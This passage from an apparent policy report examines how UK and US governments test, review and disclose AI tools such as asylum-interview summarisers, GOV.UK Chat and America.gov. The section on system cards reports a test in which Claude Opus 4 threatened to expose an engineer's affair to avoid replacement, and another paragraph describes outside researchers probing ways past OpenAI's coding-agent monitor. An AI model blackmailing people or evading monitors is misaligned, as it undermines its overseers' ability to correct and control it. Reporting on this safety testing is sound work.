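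Ministers also defend the testing. Norris said in an earlier answer that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the pilots' methods. According to the pilot evaluation, the Home Office completed equality impact assessments for both tools, and its designers limited what the policy search tool can do so that caseworkers would not rely on it too much. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", that the department regularly monitors them and that it will publish updated evaluations (Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026)).

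The best part of this answer is the duty to read everything. A caseworker who has read the whole transcript knows about the arrest even if the summary omits or misstates it. In *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), Sara Alsherif of Open Rights Group and Sanjana Deen object that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against its source. Caseworkers could be required to read the transcript without being required to compare it with the summary. If they do read it all, the lack of a required comparison matters less, although a misleading summary could still affect how they read the transcript.

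The time saving raises doubt about whether caseworkers still read the full transcripts. The pilot measured the 23-minute saving on the task of reviewing transcripts, so Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the case, because people read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and the Home Office designed the tool partly for caseworkers returning to a case after a break. But knowing the outline seems unlikely to explain all of a one-third cut in review time. The department could find out how much caseworkers read by recording how long they keep each transcript open and how far they scroll.

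Its monthly check does not fill this gap. Assessors can see that a decision letter mentions the transcript, but they do not check the summary, so they would not notice if a caseworker had relied on a faulty one. It is also unclear how much training caseworkers get in using the tools. Alsherif and Deen report that the minister cited a general course called "AI for all", with no details of its content or length.

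The Home Office does not plan an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". This is a poor reason, because an audit is most useful while the designers can still change the tool, and the "early deployment" already covers every asylum caseworker in the country. The department also confirmed that it had not followed the government's AI playbook. It explained this by referring to the pilots, which came before the playbook, but both rollouts came after it.

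So far, ministers cannot point to faster decisions in the overall figures to justify the risk of using the tools. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. The tools may not be the cause. For example, there were fewer cases to decide because the number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June.

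The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work in this area, may look into the tools. The inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information but will not confirm its plans until it publishes next year's priorities. In 2025 the inspectorate found that one of the tools varied in "effectiveness and reliability". The data protection regulator is investigating the department's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they had.

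### What the lawyers think

Open Rights Group also commissioned a legal opinion from three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and published it in March 2026. They concluded that parts of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful. Their main points, as summarised in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, are these:

- Fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it is using AI and how, and to show them the summaries.
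- A caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook relevant evidence or decide on a material error of fact, and either could make the decision unlawful.
- The department has a duty to make reasonable inquiries before it acts. Here that may include finding out how accurate the tools are, whether they are biased and whether something other than AI could save as much time.
- The summaries contain sensitive personal data, so data protection law requires them to be accurate and open to the applicant.
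- The Home Office has not published its equality assessments, so it cannot demonstrate that it has met the equality duty.

This is advice to a campaign group, and no court has ruled on it. The second point also depends on how often caseworkers rely on summaries without reading the evidence, which nobody outside the department knows. If caseworkers always read all the evidence, as ministers say, the point is much weaker.

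The first point is the most persuasive, partly because acting on it would also improve the review. An applicant can already correct the record of her interview. She knows better than anyone whether the summary has left out her brother's arrest, and she has every reason to check carefully. At present the Home Office does not tell her that a summary exists. Showing it to her would take time and often require an interpreter, which might use up much of the 23 minutes. That seems justified for a refusal, where a missed fact could send someone back to danger.

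### How well people catch errors

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, affects some errors more than others. A reviewer may notice a wrong date in a summary because the date is on the page, but she can find an omission only by reading the source or already knowing what it contains.

People are also more likely to accept AI advice that fits their existing biases, according to research cited in Open Rights Group's January paper. A caseworker who already doubts an applicant's story may not question a summary that leaves out the best evidence for it. Reviewers of consultation themes face a milder version of the problem when they see the tool's answer before forming their own.

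The Home Office's sample also suggests that reviewers find it hard to agree on faults. Forty-five summaries failed the first check, but only 30 failed the second review. If all 45 went to that review, experts whose whole task was to find faults overturned at least a third of their colleagues' fail verdicts. A caseworker who also has a decision to write will probably be less consistent.

Better models can make the reviewer's job harder. If 15% of summaries are faulty, a caseworker has only a 20% chance of seeing ten good ones in a row (0.85¹⁰), so she gets regular reminders to be careful. If the rate falls to 1%, the chance rises to 90%. She will then go weeks without finding a faulty summary, and most people would start to skim. The number of errors that get through could still fall, but by a smaller percentage than the model's error rate.

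Some mistakes get past everyone in the department. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused the asylum claim of a Moroccan woman and her child. It is unclear whether either of the two tools was involved. If the judge was right, the official who wrote the refusal missed the error, and it was discovered only because the case went to court.

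None of this gives a value for c, and the Home Office has not published one.

### The veterans' contracts

In one American case, almost none of the conditions for human review held. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE with no background in government or health care, wrote a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day, with AI writing some of the code, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Veterans Affairs had at least 76,000.

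The tool used older OpenAI models that the department already had access to. It gave them only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, and prompted them to output the contract's value and whether it was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the department could do without. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

Many of the answers were wrong. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged the department's internet service on the grounds that connectivity was too far removed from patient care. It failed to extract any details from a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, but still marked the contract as "munchable". ProPublica examined the tool's instructions and found that the only ones written in response to past mistakes told it to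 flag more contracts.

Lavingia admitted that the code had flaws and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output. He said in his defence that no contract ended "without human review" and that staff had corrected the wrong values. The department also said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

That last claim is believable because the wrong values were easy to catch. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would be worth more than $37 billion, and anyone who sorted the list by value would see the same figure over and over. Reviewers could also look up the true amounts in a public database. The judgement that a service was not essential was much harder to check, because a reviewer needed to know what the service did in a particular hospital. The people who knew that had little opportunity to explain it.

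Before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to save a contract from an earlier DOGE list sometimes had only a few hours to respond, and an internal email limited their responses to 255 characters. ProPublica does not report whether the same limits applied to his list. Many staff said they could not see who made the final decisions. The department has cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts that the tool flagged, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. People may have reviewed all of these contracts and decided to cancel them, but the department has released too little information to show what the review changed.

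Asylum caseworkers are in a better position because they have the whole transcript and the decision is formally theirs. Yet both departments respond to evidence of their tools' errors by pointing to the people who handle the output, without giving evidence of what those people catch.

### What labs leave to the customer

Labs generally leave human review to their customers. Bot Mutiny reports that when WIRED asked OpenAI about the asylum tools, the company replied that it was working to make its models more accurate and would retire GPT-4 in January. This division makes sense because OpenAI does not set caseworkers' targets or decide whether they may see the transcript. But it means the lab's safety tests contain no evidence for the third premise, so the Home Office has to supply all of it.

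Labs have a similar problem with their own AI agents, as OpenAI's experience shows. OpenAI runs a system that monitors its internal coding agents, and in March 2026 it said that less than 0.1% of their traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. Outside testers later estimated that about 10% of eligible traffic had probably gone unmonitored between May and July, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks inside the company looking for ways past the monitor, and found several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

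The Home Office could test its caseworkers in a similar way. It could take 200 closed cases, put one known fault into each summary, mix these cases with others whose summaries are sound, and ask caseworkers to decide the claims as usual. Half the faults should be omissions. If caseworkers caught 80% of the faults, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, and the department would have its first figure for c. At the pilot's pace of 49 minutes per transcript, reading the 200 faulty cases would take about 160 hours, and adding 200 sound ones would double that. By comparison, if the tool really saves 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases, it saved nearly 27,000 hours in its first four months.

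## What is published before and after release

People outside the Home Office cannot plant faults in its summaries to see who notices, so they depend on what the department publishes. In Britain, public bodies fill in a standard form for each tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and GDS publishes the completed form, called a record, on GOV.UK. The public can learn from a record that a tool exists and who is responsible for it, but the record may not include evidence that the tool is safe. Departments have published records without test results, and have also published test results for tools that have no record.

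### How the standard works

The standard was voluntary when the government introduced it in November 2021. On 6 February 2024, records became mandatory for central government, starting with 17 large departments. Each department had to list its tools that met the criteria and write a record for each one (Government Digital Service, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the detailed rules that December.

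The policy applies to all government departments and to arm's-length bodies that serve the public or regularly deal with it. Arm's-length bodies are public organisations that ministers do not run directly, such as HM Land Registry. Councils and police forces can also publish records, and some have.

A tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or has "a significant influence" on a decision that affects people. Meaningfully assisting a decision is enough, even if an official makes the final decision. This test is much wider than the American test of a "principal basis". GOV.UK Chat needs a record because the public uses it, and the policy gives the analysis of consultation replies as an example of a use that needs one. Using Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings does not require a record. Staff assistants such as Redbox and Minute probably don't need one either, unless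 officials use them on people's cases.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) divides the form into two tiers. Tier 1 is a single sheet for the general public, with the tool's name, a short description and a contact address. Tier 2 has eight sheets, mainly for journalists, researchers, campaigners and other public bodies.

| Tier 2 sheet | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Owner and responsibility | Team, senior responsible owner, suppliers and their access to data |
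| Description and rationale | What the tool does, its benefits, the previous process, alternatives |
| Deployment context | Human review, number of users, training, appeals |
| Tool specification | Design, inputs, outputs, maintenance |
| Model specification | Name, version, task, performance, test data |
| Development data | Source, quantity, cleaning, sensitive attributes |
| Operational data | What the tool processes in use, and who can see it |
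| Risks and impact assessments | Assessments completed, known risks, what the team did about them |

Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, according to the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). The team that runs the tool, its senior owner and the press office must then clear it. A central team checks that the language is plain and the fields are complete, but the guidance describes this as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". A published record therefore doesn't mean anyone outside the department has judged the tool. For GOV.UK Chat, even the central team belongs to GDS.

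A department decides what to leave out by imagining that someone has requested the full record under freedom of information law. It publishes everything it would release in response, and removes or blurs any details it would black out. It can withhold the whole record only in rare cases, such as when it could not confirm that the tool exists. Under the policy, departments should avoid applying the exemption for commercial secrets too broadly and should tell suppliers in advance how much openness to expect.

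### When a record is due

The policy does not require teams to publish a tool's record before launch, so citizens may not know about the tool in time to object. It covers tools that a body is "currently using", and the duty to publish begins when a tool reaches its pilot stage, though teams may publish earlier. The policy also sets no deadline for publication, so a department already using a tool can say that the record is on its way.

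The guidance encourages teams to start the form while they are still designing the tool, when the questions about risk are more useful. But it is inconsistent about which tools belong in the public repository. One passage limits the repository to tools in production, while another also includes pilots.

The record for GOV.UK Chat is dated 7 October 2025, about five months before GDS opened the tool to everyone with the GOV.UK app but eleven months after the website pilot began. Unless GDS had published an earlier version, people were using the tool for some time before they could read its record. i.AI did better with Consult, at least formally, by publishing the record in May 2025, when it listed the tool's phase as "Pre-deployment" and the policy did not yet require a record. But the Scottish Government had already tried Consult on a real consultation by then.

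### GOV.UK Chat's record, field by field

The Government Digital Service record for GOV.UK Chat is roughly 2,500 words long.

| Part | What GDS entered | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A chatbot that answers from GOV.UK guidance | Most of it, by using the app |
| Owner | The Director of Products and Services; Anthropic as the third party | Who holds the post, but not the terms of the deal with Anthropic |
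| Rationale | Faster and easier than browsing the site | Nothing, because GDS gives no figures here |
| Deployment | Up to 2,000 users for four weeks | That this is now out of date |
| Tool and model | Claude Sonnet 4, with the exact version | Anthropic's own documents about the model, but not whether GDS still uses it |
| Performance | Names of the test methods | Nothing, because there are no scores and the test questions are private |
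| Data | About 100,000 pages of guidance; users' questions kept for 12 months | The pages, but not the storage or deletion of questions |
| Risks | Jailbreaking and inaccurate answers; three assessments completed in September 2025 | Nothing in the assessments, because GDS does not link to them |

Readers can easily test some entries. GDS states that the tool rejects any question containing an email address, and a reader can check this by typing one in. Readers can also compare entries with each other. GDS lists Anthropic as the only third party, but elsewhere in the record it explains that Amazon hosts the model and that a Google system analyses the questions and answers. GDS may have understood the field to mean companies that helped with development, but someone who read only that field would get an incomplete picture of who supplies the service.

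GDS writes in the field for human review that users can see the source pages and should check them. This honestly makes clear that no official reads the answer before the user does, which leaves the review to the person who needs the tool's help.

The entry on performance is the weakest. GDS describes automated scoring, manual review and red-teaming, and says the manual reviews produce estimates "for internal communication and stakeholder alignment". So GDS had figures, or at least could produce them, but left them out. The guidance suggests including measures such as precision, recall and F1, and any tests for bias, but leaves the choice to the team.

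That guidance includes a worked example about a fictional council with a tool that allocates school places. The council sets a minimum fairness score of 0.85 and says it reconfigures the model if the score falls below that. It also links to its data protection and equality assessments. GDS's real record has no minimum score and no links, and it doesn't list an equality assessment, though GDS may well have done one.

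The record is also out of date, so a reader would conclude that the chatbot was a four-week trial after which GDS would remove access. The guidance only recommends that teams review their records every few months, so an outdated record does not clearly break a rule.

i.AI's record for Consult, which the Government Digital Service also hosts, shows that the same form can hold real evidence. In an early test, Consult agreed with a senior adviser on 62% of themes, against 70% to 73% for two human reviewers. i.AI summarised this as Consult losing to one reviewer and doing comparatively well against the other, which is generous, since 62% is lower than both. But readers can make that objection only because i.AI published the numbers. It also admitted to unresolved legal concerns about whether officials would still properly read and consider every reply.

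Other parts of Consult's record are less satisfactory. i.AI reports a completed data protection assessment in one field, but in another it says its data protection advisers told it that the departments using the tool were responsible for the assessments. Both statements could be true if i.AI did an assessment voluntarily. The record also describes a limited number of test users, while the Government Digital Service roadmap gives a figure of 38 live consultations across 10 departments.

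### The missing records

GOV.UK had 155 records in November 2026, according to *Document type*, a page in its technical documentation. That was up from 59 in May 2025 and 125 in April 2026. The April figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. But the documentation already listed 155 in June, so either publication has stalled or the count is out of date. The government has not published how many tools need a record, so nobody outside it can calculate what share have one.

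The government met its target for the end of 2025, but the target was narrow. The Government Digital Service (GDS) describes it as covering tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so tools they had overlooked or started using later did not count. The target also left out arm's-length bodies. GDS nevertheless writes that the exercise "gives us a full picture" of central government's services.

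Alsherif and Deen reported in June 2026 that neither of the two asylum tools was in the repository. The Home Office might argue that it was using neither tool in March 2025, since it had finished its pilots in December 2024 and did not roll out the search tool until July 2025. That could explain why the target did not cover them, but not why they still had no record a year later, when both were in national use.

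The policy seems to cover both Home Office tools. One of its examples of a tool that needs a record is one that summarises text from members of the public for officials who will make decisions based on it. An interview transcript is not quite a written submission, but the policy also covers any tool that meaningfully assists a decision affecting someone's rights, whatever their nationality. The exemptions would not justify leaving out the whole record. The Home Office has published an evaluation of both tools, so it cannot claim that their existence is secret. It could publish a record without the details that might help someone deceive the system.

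The Home Office has not published the impact assessments either. Norris's colleague Mike Tapp told Parliament in April 2026 that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessments. It was updating the equality assessments and intended to publish them "in due course", after the summariser was in full operation. Alsherif and Deen add that the Home Office has refused to release the summariser's prompt. An applicant's lawyer therefore cannot see what the model was told to look for or leave out in an interview.

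### Evidence outside the records

Much of the useful evidence about these tools is in other places.

| Tool | Record | Test results | Code and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Yes, without scores | In blog posts | Most of the code, but not the prompts |
| Consult | Yes, with early scores | In full evaluations | Open |
| Asylum tools | None as of June 2026 | In a pilot evaluation, with later error rates obtained by campaigners | Home Office refused to release the summariser's prompt |

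The Home Office published its evaluation in April 2025, three months before it rolled out the search tool and a year before it rolled out the summariser, but it did not publish a record in advance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) published its record for GOV.UK Chat before the full release, but did not publish its account of how it measures a good answer until May 2026, two months after the tool opened to app users. The Home Office's evaluation was more useful for judging safety because it included an error rate, while GDS's record was more useful for finding out who was responsible.

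Open code lets outsiders check how a tool works. A programmer can read how ThemeFinder, the package inside Consult, splits replies into batches and merges similar themes, then run it on replies she has already sorted. If it loses a theme, she can find the step where this happens. i.AI also released the code for Redbox, whose technology has informed newer tools including GOV.UK Chat, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). Another government could learn from Redbox even though i.AI has stopped developing it.

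Open code is good evidence of an LLM tool's design but weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong, because its behaviour depends heavily on things outside the code, such as the model, the prompts and the documents it searches. For example, GOV.UK Chat's code shows that a check on the answer exists, but not the rules that the check applies. Readers also cannot be sure that the published version is the one in use.

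Engineers sometimes also publish decision records, short notes that set out a choice, the alternatives and the drawbacks. GDS's 2024 note on its output guardrails served this purpose and described the drawbacks of the chosen design, which the official record leaves out. Engineers write such notes for colleagues who will maintain the system, which may be why the notes are franker than a form that the press office has to clear.

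Full evaluations are the best of these sources because they give the method along with the result. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, for example, shows which answers people coded blind, so readers can judge the scores accordingly. A department could easily link to a report like this from the performance field of its record.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, has tried a different kind of outside check, which gauges public opinion of specific AI tools and summarises the result in a label. Its first pilot was on Consult. Officials can learn from this whether people would accept the tool, but people may be comfortable with a tool that makes mistakes they cannot see. Nesta recommends using the results alongside technical evaluations.

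According to the Open Government Partnership, an international organisation that promotes transparency, research for the standard found that members of the public might not seek out this information themselves but wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it for them. Records without scores hamper those specialists most. In March 2026 GDS assessed how well the records increase public understanding and trust, though more trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves it.

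### The American inventory

US agencies publish lists of their AI uses instead of a separate document for each tool. An executive order started these inventories in 2020, and a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, requires agencies to keep them and share them with the public as far as practicable. The 2024 lists had more than 1,700 entries, a number that is not comparable with Britain's 155 records because the American lists include back-office uses that the British policy leaves out. The American lists leave out most military and intelligence uses.

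An inventory entry is usually a row in a spreadsheet, with much less explanation than a British record. But some columns record specific compliance steps, such as whether anyone has completed an independent review. This allowed FedScoop to find that NASA's assurances about its high-impact tool did not match the agency's inventory. The British form has no field for independent review, so a department that skipped one would not have to report that on the form.

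The lists also leave out some projects, such as the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot. GSA's Chief SI Officer is responsible for its list, and GSA's website still offered the 2025 list in October 2026. Because the list is yearly, a new service such as America.gov may not appear on it until months after its launch.

### How a system card compares

GDS's record lists Claude Sonnet 4, the model GDS was using at the time, so the natural comparison is Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, even though both models are now old.

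| | GOV.UK Chat record | Claude 4 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 2,500 words | About 120 pages |
| Test results | Methods, without scores | Scores for harmful requests, bias, hacking and other risks |
| Admitted failures | General warnings about jailbreaks and wrong answers | Specific failures, with examples and rates |
| Author | GDS | Anthropic, including findings from outside testers |
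| Timing | Around the start of the app pilot | The day of release |

Anthropic was frank about some of the failures. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic also disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4. GDS used a smaller model, but a department that published its own tool's worst results in this much detail would give the public far more than the ATRS requires.

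Labs sometimes publish a system card well after releasing the model. The record for Consult links to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which came out in August 2024, nearly three months after the model. A system card is also a company's account of its own product, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests because the lab keeps many of the questions private.

The record states the accountable official's post, where the tool fits into a service and how long GDS keeps people's questions, none of which a system card for a general-purpose model can cover. The sensible reform would be to keep the record's fields and also report scores and failures, starting with the wrong answers that GDS's own reviewers have already found.

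### Deadlines and fines

American states have begun to require by law the kind of reports that labs have published voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

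A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

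These laws are narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave thousands of pensioners the wrong income limit would fall far below that threshold. California's incident reports go to officials and are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only summaries. Neither law applies to GDS or GSA, because they rent their models.

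The British ATRS, by contrast, is government policy, not a statute. It sets no fines for failing to publish a record and does not require departments to report incidents. The data protection regulator can fine a department for mishandling personal data, but not for a missing record.

The government encourages publication mainly through its control of spending. A department that seeks approval for a large or risky digital project must show that it has published a record or explain how it plans to. A department that answers "no" must explain why it cannot comply, but that answer "will not lead to an automatic rejection", according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). A tool that a small team builds cheaply on a rented model may never face this check, because the check applies only to spending that the government rates as high-risk or puts under close control.

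Freedom of information law has more force, and DWP had to answer a request made under it in January 2025. The requester asked for a list of the AI tools due to get transparency records, the timetable, and any assessment of why DWP had not complied. Records had been mandatory for almost a year, and DWP had not yet published one. DWP replied that it held no timetable and no such assessment. It held the list but refused to release it on the grounds that it intended to publish the records eventually.

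In ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), the Information Commissioner, who enforces this law as well as data protection, rejected the argument. Some of the tools were already in use or close to it, and he did not think it fair to make the public wait indefinitely for a list of names. He gave DWP 30 days to release the names it had not already published, and warned that the High Court could treat a failure to comply as contempt. The decision came in September, almost eight months after the request. It covered only the list, so DWP still had no deadline for publishing the records themselves.

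## Releasing in stages and changing a tool after launch

When a team writes a transparency record before launch, it can only predict how people will use the tool. To find out, it can release the tool to a few people, study what happens and then decide whether to let in more. A fault that appears early harms fewer people, and the team can fix it before the next stage.

Releasing in stages improves safety only if someone examines the tool's answers to users and the team is willing to delay the next stage if the results are poor. The number of users is not evidence of safety on its own.

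### From a dozen testers to the GOV.UK app

The Government Digital Service (GDS) planned its first experiment with GOV.UK Chat, in 2023, as five phases of a couple of weeks each. According to its published findings, the team decided what it wanted to learn before each phase and used the results to choose the next step. GDS then ran two public pilots before releasing the tool in the GOV.UK app.

| Stage | Who could use it | Questions asked |
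|---|---|---|
| Phases 1 to 3, 2023 | Officials, some of whom tried to break it | Not reported |
| Phase 4, 2023 | A dozen users | Not reported |
| Phase 5, late 2023 | 1,000 people whom GDS invited | Not reported |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 users | 23,838 |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 users of a test version of the app | 2,670 |
| Soft launch, from 26 March 2026 | Anyone with the app; more than 7,800 people used it by mid-May | More than 15,000 |
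| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | The app's 563,000 registered users | Not reported |

*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) gives the number of registered users, who must opt in before using the chatbot.

The tool's answers in 2023 were less accurate than GDS wanted, so it did not start another public test for about a year. In the meantime it improved the answers, added guardrails and had specialists at HMRC score the results. GDS then advertised the web pilot only on selected business pages and used a waiting list, so it could control how fast the number of users grew.

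The web pilot led to changes too. The tool gave no answer when the wording of a question kept it from answering with confidence, so GDS enabled it to ask people what they meant. For the app pilot, GDS went back to a much smaller group. This was sensible because GDS had changed the model's supplier and redesigned the screens, so some of the evidence from the web pilot no longer applied.

The smaller app pilot may have been the better test for rare mistakes. GDS scored 1,084 answers from the web pilot, about 5% of the total, and reviewed 1,338 from the app pilot, or half. If one answer in 1,000 were faulty, the web pilot would have produced about 24 faulty answers, but GDS would have had only a 66% chance of scoring at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁸⁴). The app pilot would have produced two or three, and GDS would have had a 74% chance of reviewing at least one. Adding users helps to protect the public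 only if the team also reads more answers or has software that reliably picks out the bad ones.

The Government Digital Service published the main results of both pilots on 16 March 2026, and the soft launch came ten days later. Outsiders therefore had very little time to question the results before the tool opened to everyone with the app.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) did not publicise the chatbot during its soft launch. It wanted to see how people used the chatbot in real conditions and whether the safety measures worked. Seven weeks later, about 1.4% of the app's registered users had tried it. Not publicising the chatbot was a simple way to limit exposure without turning anyone away, but people who find a new feature by themselves are probably more confident with technology than those who come later.

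GDS has published much less since the official launch. In July the Government Digital Service (2026) reported that "thousands of people" were using the chatbot, which was already true in May. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), from August, still calls it experimental and gives no new accuracy figures. New users see three screens that explain what the chatbot is for, warn that AI can make mistakes and describe how GDS uses their conversations. Users told GDS that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from a government. That impression may make them less likely to check its answers.

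Some of the evidence since launch comes from outside government. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group had found the tool's wrong answer about heating payments, but still thought in July that the tool could help people find the right guidance.

### What GDS watches

According to the Government Digital Service (GDS), software tracks GOV.UK Chat's live performance and flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so the team can look back at them. GDS's *govuk-chat-monitoring* describes a separate program that identifies "unintended responses", but the program is private, so outsiders cannot see its criteria or how many such responses it finds.

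Engineers also get alerts about the system itself. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Alerts* lists alerts for problems such as slow responses, overloaded servers and nearly reaching the model supplier's usage limits. The list dates from October 2024, and GDS warns that it may be out of date. These alerts are necessary, but a wrong answer would not trigger any of them, so GDS depends on its other checks to find wrong answers.

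When a team changes a tool, it can run a set of test questions and compare the tool's output with the expected output. *govuk-chat-evaluation*, from the Government Digital Service (GDS), explains that each test targets one component, which helps to locate faults. It also mentions using Amazon's Nova models as judges, which reduces the risk of a judge favouring its own model family when Claude writes the answers. GDS wants every change to improve at least one of its six criteria without making another worse.

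GDS also has a rule against fixes aimed at particular questions. If the chatbot gives a pensioner the wrong answer about her heating payment, GDS has to find out why the tool failed, for instance because the search missed the income limit, and make a change that works across the site rather than write in the correct answer. The rule stops the team from patching only the questions that journalists ask. However, a general fix takes longer, and the next pensioner may get the same wrong answer while GDS works on it. Sometimes an editor could help sooner by rewriting the page that the tool reads.

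### America.gov opens to everyone

The US government released America.gov to the whole American public at once. Trump unveiled it at an event in Washington on 29 September 2026, where the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave one of the demonstrations. Trump also signed an order that makes the site "the single point of entry" for the online federal services it covers.

The US government's AI chatbot answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources, and people can speak to it or upload a PDF. GSA hosts the infrastructure and Google is a technology partner, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). Trump thanked Joe Gebbia, Edward Coristine and Chief Brand Architect Peter Arnell for their work on the chatbot, and credited Musk with the original idea of transforming government through technology.

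Gebbia said America.gov was "trained specifically on one official source of truth", the US government. This is misleading if taken literally, because the site runs on Gemini and Grok, which Google and Musk's company trained on far more than government websites. He probably meant that the tool searches official pages and answers from them, as GOV.UK Chat does. He also said changes to those pages reach America.gov immediately, which fits a search system much better than a newly trained model.

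A privacy notice above the chat tells people to share only what is necessary and warns that the site may use their approximate location. It says the AI providers do not keep questions or answers. America.gov itself may store an answer for up to two hours, filed under a hash of the question, which is a code calculated from the question's text. The same text always produces the same code, so the site can recognise a repeated question without storing its words.

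Keeping so little is good for privacy, but it could make mistakes harder to investigate. If the site has no other record of conversations, officials could not count in November how many people received a wrong deadline in October. GDS chose instead to keep conversations for a year. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but a team that deletes conversations quickly needs to review a sample before deleting them.

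The White House did not immediately answer FedScoop's questions about the site's privacy protections or the contracts behind it. It was also unclear how the government bought the AI. FedScoop's launch report mentions no pilot, accuracy score or red-teaming. The studio may have tested the chatbot privately, and it had time to, since Trump said the project started "almost on day one" of his administration. Vought's memorandum may not have required any tests, because a chatbot that directs people to other websites is not obviously a principal basis for a decision.

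### The 2020 election

When people asked the chatbot about politics on launch day, it contradicted Trump about the 2020 election, climate change and presidential term limits (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). Democratic Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of its statement that Joe Biden had won and called it a straight answer.

Within a day the chatbot's answers had changed, although reporters saw the change at different times.

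- On 29 September, Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, reported that it had already stopped answering the question of who won.
- The same day, it told the news agency AFP that official federal assessments had not found enough fraud to change the result. On 30 September it replied to the same question, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."
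- Also on 30 September, some users got answers about the election while others got refusals, as Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported.

The cause of the change is not publicly known. The White House told American media that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", which does not explain it. Weissert's headline attributes the change to the White House, but the AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), says it is unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings.

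The refusal sounds like the result of a written rule, but several things could have produced it. Someone may have added an instruction or tightened a filter, or the site may have sent the question to a different model. Answers are stored for two hours, which could explain why some users still got the old reply after a change. Models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

An instruction limited to elections would fit what reporters saw, and it could have come from a politician or from an engineer who wanted to keep the tool out of politics. A general order not to contradict the president seems unlikely, because on 30 September the chatbot still rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing official price data.

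### Who may change an answer

A government chatbot can reasonably stay out of politics. GOV.UK Chat's guardrails block political rhetoric, and few people would want an official tool to recommend a party. But whether federal officials found widespread fraud in the 2020 election is a factual question, and America.gov had answered it from official documents. Declining to answer leaves the public with less information on a subject in which the president has a personal interest.

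Anyone can check whether such a rule is neutral by asking the chatbot the same questions about several elections. If it declines to say who won in 2016, 2020 and 2024, the rule is at least consistent. If it declines only for 2020, either somebody has singled out that result or a filter is reacting to words people often use about it. The test cannot establish who made the change or why.

The team could keep a record inside government of each change to the tool's instructions or filters, including who asked for it, who approved it, the reason, and the results of tests before and after. The tests matter even if the motive is innocent. A hasty rule against discussing elections might also block a question about how to register to vote, and the team would probably not notice unless its test set included such questions.

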